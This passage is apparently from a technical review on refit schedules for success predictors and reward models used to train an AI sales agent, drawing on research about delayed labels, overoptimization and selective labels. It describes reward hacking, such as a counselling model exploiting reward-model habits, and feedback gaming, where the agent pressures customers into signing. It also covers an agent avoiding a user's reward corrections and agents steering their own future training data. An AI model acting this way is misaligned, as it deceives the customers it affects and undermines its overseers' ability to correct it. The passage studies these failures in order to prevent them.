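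If ε is 0.4, the prediction and outcome eventually agree at 5. If the developer refits every round, each refit leaves 80 percent of the distance to that point, so reducing the distance a hundredfold takes 21 refits, one per round. If the developer waits for the outcome to settle after every refit, each refit leaves 67 percent, so 12 are enough. But the outcome takes about five rounds to settle each time, so those 12 refits take about 60 rounds. If ε is between 0.5 and 1, neither schedule converges, although refitting would converge for a population without memory.

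In general, Brown and colleagues prove a faster rate of convergence for refitting every round than for waiting. In a case they consider where several groups of people hear about a new model at different times, both schedules converge after a similar number of rounds, but waiting requires fewer refits. A team should therefore refit every round if time is scarce and refits take few resources, and wait if each refit takes many.

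For the sales team, slow customer reactions are a separate problem from slow labels. If customers take two quarters to tire of a case study, the team can pause for 100 days and get complete labels on the current version, but still miss part of the reaction. Refitting more often wouldn't reveal the missing part either.

The team also needs to compare refit schedules carefully. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can reduce its error by learning from the current data or by steering people toward behaviour that is easier to predict. If the signing rate is 30 percent, a constant forecast of 0.30 has a Brier score of 0.21. If the agent gets so much worse that only 2 percent of customers sign, a constant forecast of 0.02 scores about 0.02, so the predictor looks far better even though the company has lost most of its sales.

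A forecaster that plans ahead may have an incentive to influence the outcomes it predicts. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) analyses forecasters that minimize their error over time while accounting for people's reactions. When people tend to do what the forecast says, the forecasts that minimize error can push outcomes toward near certainty, because certain outcomes are easier to predict. When people react against the forecast, this happens only if the reaction is strong and the forecaster updates faster than people adapt. An ordinary refit doesn't plan ahead, but the result is another reason to judge a refit schedule by the signing rate rather than the predictor's error.

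### Why the experiments disagree

Asghari and colleagues favour frequent refits, while Ackermann and colleagues got better results from long intervals. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain this:

| Experiment | New data at each refit | What restarts | Basis of comparison | Better schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Labels on the current policy's answers | Both models in the periodic version, neither in the online version | Same number of labels | After every batch |
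| Ackermann and colleagues | None | Optimizer and value function | Same original labels, at the end of training and at equal divergence | Longest interval tested |
| Mendler-Dünner and colleagues | Data from the current model | Nothing | Same number of data points or releases | Depends on how strongly the data respond |

In the first experiment, labels arrived immediately. Refitting every batch instead of every 400 batches reduced the average age of the newest labels from 200 batches to half a batch. If the labels had arrived 2,000 batches late, the same change would have reduced that age from 2,200 batches to 2,000.5, or by 9 percent. Frequent refits might then have helped much less, although the update method would also have mattered.

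In the second experiment, refitting more often could only reweight the old labels sooner, and it meant more frequent resets. Ackermann and colleagues recommend training the policy until it converges on the current reward model before refitting. Waiting makes sense when a refit is disruptive and adds no new outcomes, but it would be risky when new outcomes are available that could reveal that the policy is exploiting an error.

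The sales team is somewhere between the two. A daily refit would add new labels, but only for proposals from at least 93 days ago. If each refit restarted parts of training, the team would go through about 30 restarts a month to make its labels 13 percent newer. It can avoid most of that repeated work by adjusting the existing predictor a little each day and using a training method without a value function, such as GRPO. Daily refits would then be reasonable even for a small improvement. If every refit needs a full retraining and a week of checks, monthly refits are easier to justify.

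### Refits triggered by drift or saturated rewards

A team can refit when a measurement suggests that the predictor needs it, instead of following a fixed schedule. Two papers from late 2026 test such triggers, one for a classifier with delayed labels and one for a language model in training.

Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, use a bandit algorithm to decide when to update a model that predicts whether flights will arrive more than 15 minutes late. After each batch of 200 flights, the algorithm uses measures of drift and recent performance to choose whether to update the model or wait. Its reward rises when the model improves and falls with computing time and the number of updates. The main performance measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of late flights that the model identifies with the share of its warnings that are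 correct.

The algorithm made only about 9 updates in nearly 600 batches and averaged an F1 score of 0.207. Updating every 10 batches gave 0.172, and updating whenever measured drift stayed high for three batches gave 0.155. The algorithm also beat a fixed schedule with a similar number of updates, so the timing of updates seems to have mattered as well as their frequency.

The researchers then delayed the labels:

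| Label delay | Average number of updates | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.2 | 0.206 |
| 2 batches | 9.2 | 0.207 |
| 5 batches | 9.2 | 0.208 |
| 10 batches | 8.2 | 0.223 |

The delay did no visible harm, but the test is a weak guide because the underlying model could barely tell late flights from punctual ones, so delayed labels could hardly make it worse. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on late and on punctual flights, was 0.506, where guessing gives 0.5. About 17.5 percent of flights were late, so calling every flight late would give an F1 score of about 0.30, higher than any schedule achieved. The flights also didn't respond to the predictions, whereas a sales agent in training changes its proposals to raise the predictor's score.

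The choice of metric mattered much more than the delay. When Valli V and Ji rewarded the algorithm for improvements in ordinary accuracy instead of F1, it made 169 updates instead of 8, and the F1 score fell from 0.229 to 0.181. A sales team would face a similar choice, since most proposals fail and a predictor that always forecasts failure can be highly accurate.

In the second paper, *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train a language model with 8 billion parameters to write both answers and rubrics (lists of criteria for grading answers). A smaller, fixed judge model scores the answers using the rubrics. Over time, the judge may give every answer in a group nearly the same high score, which leaves GRPO with almost nothing to learn from.

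The trigger tracks the share of groups with high and nearly equal scores. When a moving average of that share passes a threshold, training switches from answers to rubrics, using pairs of answers that the old rubrics failed to separate clearly. It switches back when the rubrics stop improving. The model averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks with this trigger, compared with 71.3 when it switched every 50 steps and 71.4 when it switched at random intervals.

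Part of that gain may come from more frequent refits rather than better timing. The triggered periods of answer training averaged 27 steps in the first half of the run and 21 in the second, about half as long as the fixed periods. The system also adjusts its thresholds to keep these periods near a target of 25 steps, so it resembles a flexible schedule more than a pure response to saturation. A fixed schedule of 25 steps would have been a more informative comparison.

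The sales team can use saturation to detect when its predictor no longer helps to rank proposals, but not to check whether a ranking is right. In the straight-line example, the predictor's scores for four-page and eight-page proposals were well separated but in the wrong order, so a saturation trigger would not start a refit. The rubric training used by Chen and colleagues also has no outside labels. It rewards new rubrics for separating the two answers in each pair more clearly in the old rubric's order, so it could reinforce a mistake.

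Before outcomes arrive, a trigger can use only indirect signs that customers' responses have changed, such as longer proposals, disagreement between predictors or early replies. When a trigger detects a new kind of proposal, an immediate refit doesn't help much, because complete labels on that kind are still at least 90 days away. The team would do better to slow the agent's training and send a planned number of the new proposals to customers to start collecting labels. It could then schedule a refit for the day those labels are ready.

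None of these experiments varied label latency while training a policy against a success predictor. Valli V and Ji varied it for a classifier, and the policy-training experiments used either immediate labels or no new labels. Researchers could test the effect of latency with a gold model by withholding each label for a chosen number of policy updates, training policies with several delays and refit periods, and comparing the final gold scores. If the harm from old labels grows steadily with their age, shortening the refit period should help by the same amount at every delay. If the benefit depends instead on the proportional reduction in age, it should shrink as the delay grows.

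## Whether refitting ends exploitation of the predictor or renews it

Each refit corrects errors that the sales agent has been exploiting, but it also gives the agent a new predictor with errors of its own. If those errors shrink from round to round, refitting will eventually leave little to exploit. But if the agent keeps finding new errors, refitting only changes which ones it exploits. A refit can even make the problem worse when the agent can distort the outcome that the predictor learns from.

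### Four rounds of refitting

Wolf and colleagues repeated the cycle of labelling, refitting and policy training four times. The policy had 410 million parameters and the reward models had 70 million, or 160 million in some tests. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better answer in each pair. The researchers fitted a new reward model to these labels and trained the policy on it for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

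In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original version kept a positive gold score even at such distances. The size of the improvement depended on which labels went into the refit:

| Labels used | Number in the fourth round | Result in the fourth round |
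|---|---|---|
| Latest round only | 1,000 | No collapse |
| A sample from every round | 1,000 | No collapse, slightly better scores |
| All rounds pooled | 4,000 | Best scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats |

The first two rows are good evidence that fresh labels help. The reward models in those rows had no more labels than the first round's, but policies trained on them no longer collapsed. Most of the extra benefit of pooling probably comes from having four times as many labels, since training on a sample from every round worked only slightly better than training on the latest round alone.

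Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four in every configuration. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full range of the reward model's scores with the gold model's, after putting both on the same scale. In every round, the two sets moved apart again at large divergences, fastest in the first. Refitting therefore let the policy move further before the reward model's scores became misleading, but didn't remove the limit.

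Restarting the policy from its original version in each round gave the best results. When each round continued with the previous round's policy, the policy couldn't recover from overoptimization. Its average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward models were new. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long training, which had made the policy's answers less varied and so left less for further training to select from. Starting each round partway between the previous round's first and last policies gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still didn't recover.

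Restarting from the original agent adds little time when labels are slow, because each 100-day round in the paused schedule described earlier includes only four days of training. But the rounds are long, and by the fourth, the oldest labels would be about a year old. Pooling labels that old is riskier in a changing market than with a fixed gold model.

Collecting the labels would also be riskier for the sales team. In the experiment, the policy at the end of each round wrote the answers that were labeled for the next, even if it had collapsed. Those answers can help train the next reward model to penalize similar ones, and in a simulation they do no harm. The sales team would have to send a collapsed agent's proposals to real customers. It could stop training earlier, but would then learn less about the predictor's errors that appear later in training.

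### Repairs followed by new exploits

A larger and more recent experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to patients as a counsellor. The reward model predicted which reply a clinical psychologist would prefer. The trained model's score on a separate counselling benchmark peaked at 3.69 and fell to an average of 3.39 late in training, while its reward kept rising. By the end, about 60 percent of its replies began with "Okay".

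In a second run, another language model read samples of the replies and identified 20 habits that the reward model seemed to favour. To repair the reward model, the researchers made about 15,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring reply that had none of these habits and a reply to the same patient that had at least one. They added the pairs to the roughly 30,000 original examples, fitted a new reward model and trained a policy on it. The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising, and most of the new policy's habits were different from the old ones. The two reward models were 78.5 and 78.6 percent accurate on a standard test.

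Exploitation was clearly renewed in this case, but the case is weaker evidence about refitting on real outcomes, because the researchers collected no new human labels and relied on the old reward model's scores to decide which replies were good. As with the self-labelled refits described earlier, the new model could inherit any error that was not on the list. Psychologists might have found some of those errors by comparing the latest replies.

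Baldo and colleagues got better results by penalizing the habits during training. Every five steps, the language model looked for a new habit, and each reply lost half a point of reward for every listed habit it showed. The benchmark score averaged 3.84 late in training. The sales team could use this method during the 90-day wait, because it can find repeated habits from the proposals alone, but the team would still have to guess whether customers dislike them.

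Some repairs last longer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that new policies trained from scratch on repaired reward functions performed almost as well as possible in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In the glucose simulation, however, performance got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as the one used to make the repair.

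### Errors on abandoned kinds of work

A refit can use only the outcomes of proposals that the agent sent. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. In an example from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020), an employer learns how well a candidate performs only if it hires that candidate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court can't observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

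For the sales team, selective labels make overestimates easier to correct than underestimates. If the predictor returns 0.50 for a kind of proposal that succeeds 20 percent of the time, training makes the agent write more of them, and their outcomes eventually reveal the error. If it returns 0.10 for a kind that would succeed 35 percent of the time, the agent stops writing them, so no new outcomes arrive and refitting may never correct the error.

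An old error can also return when the agent stops writing a certain kind of proposal. In the straight-line example, the line fitted to proposals of 2 and 4 pages slopes upward, so training makes the proposals longer. Once the agent writes 6 or 8 pages, a line fitted only to those proposals slopes downward, and training makes them shorter again. If the team always discards its older labels, the agent can alternate between short and long proposals forever. Each predictor exactly fits the labels it was trained on, but the signing rate stays at 25 percent, whereas a mix of 4-page and 6-page proposals would give 30 percent.

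Pooling all the labels ends this cycle. The best line through all four lengths is flat, at 0.25, which gives the agent no reason to change the length. A predictor that could fit a curve would also rate 4 and 6 pages highest. So the team needs both the old labels and a predictor flexible enough to fit them.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove that refitting on selected outcomes can lead as far from the right model as the range of possible models allows. In their example, 90 percent of loan applicants belong to group A and 10 percent to group B, and all of them would repay. The model has a single parameter θ, between zero and a fixed maximum. It estimates the chance of repayment as σ(−θ) for group A and σ(θ) for group B, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

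If the lender had outcomes for everyone, the best value of θ would be zero, which gives both groups a 50 percent chance of repaying. But if θ starts above zero, the lender accepts only group B. All of those borrowers repay, so the refit raises θ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model then gives group B a 99.3 percent chance of repaying and group A 0.7 percent. The average cross-entropy loss over all applicants rises from 0.69 to 4.5, while the loss on accepted applicants falls almost to zero. Further refits change nothing. The model is unrealistically simple, but it shows that the problem can arise even if applicants never react to the lender's decisions.

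Their remedy uses a range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants and minimizes an upper limit on the loss across that range. They prove a bound on how far each refit can be from the one that complete labels would give. The bound shrinks as the range narrows or the lender observes more outcomes. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as refitting with every outcome known.

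To measure the value of abandoned proposals without such ranges, the team would need to keep sending some of them. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives exact estimates under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded information, whether a label is observed must not depend on the outcome, and every kind of case must have a real chance of being observed. A sales agent that has stopped writing two-page proposals breaks the second condition. If the team sends them to a random 2 percent of customers, it can keep measuring their value, though each result still takes 90 days.

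Experimental evidence suggests that errors survive in this way. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues refitted reward models while training one policy, then froze the models and used them to train new policies from scratch. In a simulated running task, they varied how long the first policy trained while keeping the number of labels the same. Longer training improved the first policy but made the new ones worse. The researchers suggest that with longer training, most of the labels came from good runs, so the reward model learned too little about the poor runs a new policy starts with.

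A simpler test shows how this can happen. An agent earned its true reward by staying in the inner of two rooms. The labels therefore contained little information about the outer room, and the reward model sometimes gave high scores there by mistake. The first policy did well and rarely entered the outer room, but some new policies headed there and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced the false scores and solved the problem in this small environment.

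Pooling makes it safer to follow the advice to restart the policy in every round. A restarted policy goes back to behaviour that the latest labels may not cover, but pooling keeps the original policy's labels in the data.

### Updating an incomplete objective in time

Even a perfectly fitted predictor can mislead the agent if the outcome label omits something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a robot that pursues only some of the things a person values. Because all of these things depend on the same limited resources, the robot can eventually improve the ones in its objective only by taking resources from the others.

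They prove that pursuing any fixed, incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off, by any given amount, under two conditions. Changing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or harmful, and at least one omitted quantity must be able to fall low enough. As a small example in the spirit of their model, suppose a company values signatures a and customer trust b equally, so its total value is a + b, and its resources limit it to a² + b² ≤ 100. The agent's objective includes only signatures.

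| Signatures a | Trust b | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 14.0 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 8 | 6 | 14.0 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 10.0 |

Until a reaches 7.1, additional signatures add more value than the lost trust takes away. Beyond that point, each further signature reduces total value. A company that checks when a reaches 7 can stop the agent or change its objective before this happens, but if it waits until a reaches 9, it has already lost value.

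Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that updating the objective regularly can guarantee improvement. At each update, the person sets the objective to include the quantities that currently add the most value per unit of resources. The robot must be efficient, meaning it reduces an omitted quantity only when doing so helps its objective, and it must move slowly enough to stay within a safe distance between updates. Without the efficiency condition, the worst possible robot could do harm immediately, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off.

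Their model assumes that the person sees the current state of the world. With slow labels, the safe distance must also cover how far the agent moves during the delay. If the company updates the objective every 30 days and the results are 93 days old, the agent could safely change only about a quarter as fast as with immediate results.

The person in this model can update the objective by adding a missing quantity, whereas refitting a predictor on the same kind of label only improves its prediction of what the company already records. If the label never includes cancellations, repeated refitting will not make the predictor account for them.

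### Refits that reward pressure on customers

Suppose the agent starts pressing a few customers to sign immediately by promising that they can cancel free of charge. The team records a success as soon as a customer signs. With invented numbers, the results might be:

| | Ordinary proposals | Proposals with pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who sign within 90 days | 30% | 60% |
| Customers who sign and don't later cancel | 28.5% | 20% |
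| Predictor's estimate before the refit | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Predictor's estimate after the refit | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The incentive to press customers develops in four steps:

1. The agent writes a few proposals with pressure by chance. The current predictor has not seen this before and returns 0.30, so training doesn't favour them.
2. Many of the customers sign, and the team records successes. Most of them later cancel, but the labels stay the same.
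3. The team refits the predictor, which learns to return 0.60 for proposals with pressure.
4. Training on the new predictor makes such proposals more common.

The real outcome never enters the reward for the proposal that caused it. That outcome affects the agent only through later refits, so the agent doesn't have to plan any of this. If the agent ends up pressing every customer, the recorded signing rate doubles while the number of lasting contracts falls by 30 percent. The refit made the predictor more accurate, reducing its Brier score on proposals with pressure from 0.33 to 0.24. With more frequent refits, the agent would learn to press customers sooner.

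*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) calls similar behaviour "feedback gaming". An agent games feedback when it exploits a flaw in how people give it, for example by pressing a customer to sign. Changing the company's sales records would instead be tampering, because it changes the process that produces the feedback.

The team can fix this example by recording a success only if the contract is still in force on day 180. The label would then reflect cancellations, but it would take twice as long to arrive. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes a similar response to tampering, in which developers look for such behaviour and keep revising the outcome measure to penalize it. Cursor had to change its reward rules when Composer exploited them. The paper's main alternative is to have people rate individual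 actions instead of results. A sales manager could mark down a proposal for pressuring the customer on the day the agent writes it, without waiting to see whether the customer cancels.

Freezing the predictor would stop it from learning about new kinds of pressure, but wouldn't make it safe. If human salespeople pressed customers in the past, the first predictor already rewards pressure. A fixed predictor also keeps its other errors. The collapse in Wolf and colleagues' experiment came in the first round, before any refit. Cooper's refits against an answer key prevented a collapse that happened with a fixed reward model. Refitting on good labels therefore helps with the predictor's own errors, but errors in the labels need a different remedy.

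### Incentives to shape future training data

An agent could also choose proposals to influence the next predictor. For example, it could use a glossy layout for its best proposals and a plain one for its worst. The next predictor might then associate glossy layouts with success, so the agent could earn high rewards for weak proposals with glossy layouts.

Ordinary training gives the agent little reason to make later predictors score proposals higher, because each proposal is rewarded only once, using the current predictor's score. Pressure on customers can still be reinforced, because when it leads to a recorded success, the next predictor learns to favour the same kind of proposal. This doesn't require the agent to give up reward now for a later benefit.

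An agent that plans across several refits might behave differently. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the example of an agent that should collect diamonds but at first gets rewarded for rocks. The user corrects the reward if the agent visits. An agent that judges the future by its current reward, and expects a correction to change its later actions, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that ignores the effect of future corrections has no reason to avoid the user and ends up collecting diamonds.

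In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) examine when an agent can steer what its reward function becomes. In their example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on a parent's advice, and can earn more reward as a banker. If the child knows that the mother will recommend banking and the father medicine, it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable. If the parents always agree, the child can learn the answer by asking but can't influence it.

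Both papers suggest, as one solution, using the reward function that would have resulted if a fixed, safe policy had acted instead. The sales team could approximate this by fitting its predictor only on proposals from a fixed older agent. The agent in training would then have no influence on the labels. But the predictor would also learn nothing from that agent's work, and learning from it is the main reason to refit often.

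Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested which training methods lead a system to change its own future data. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the training method doesn't teach the system to act on it. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the performance measure stays the same.

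In one test, an agent played a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating now, but reduces the next reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The agents were supposed to defect, because the researchers trained them only on the immediate reward. Cooperation would show that training had revealed the incentive to improve future conditions.

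Agents trained with a basic method defected, as intended. Population-based training trains many agents in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. After it was added, many agents learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and the replacements were frequent. In a similar forecasting test, systems trained this way made worse forecasts to make later outcomes easier to predict.

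Selection over a longer period was one cause, because agents that improved their own future conditions looked better in the comparison. But agents also learned to cooperate when the comparison covered only one step. An agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous move, so its current reward tends to be higher. The same correlation affected Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, even without a population. In three out of five runs, Q-learning agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Training only on immediate rewards is therefore not a complete safeguard.

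Moving the agents between copies of the environment mostly solved the problem in these tests, because the benefits of each agent's earlier actions went to another agent. This remedy worked poorly in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed both readers' interests and which readers came back. There, population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also made it change the readers more.

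These were very small systems, and none of the tests used a success predictor. The sales team would face the most similar risk if it ran several versions of the agent, each with its own predictor, and every quarter copied the version with the highest predicted success. This could favour a version whose past proposals had led its predictor to overestimate success. Scoring all versions with one shared predictor would reduce that advantage, and comparing them on lasting contracts would avoid using a predictor in the choice at all. With 90-day labels, the team could make only a few such comparisons a year, which would also limit this kind of selection.
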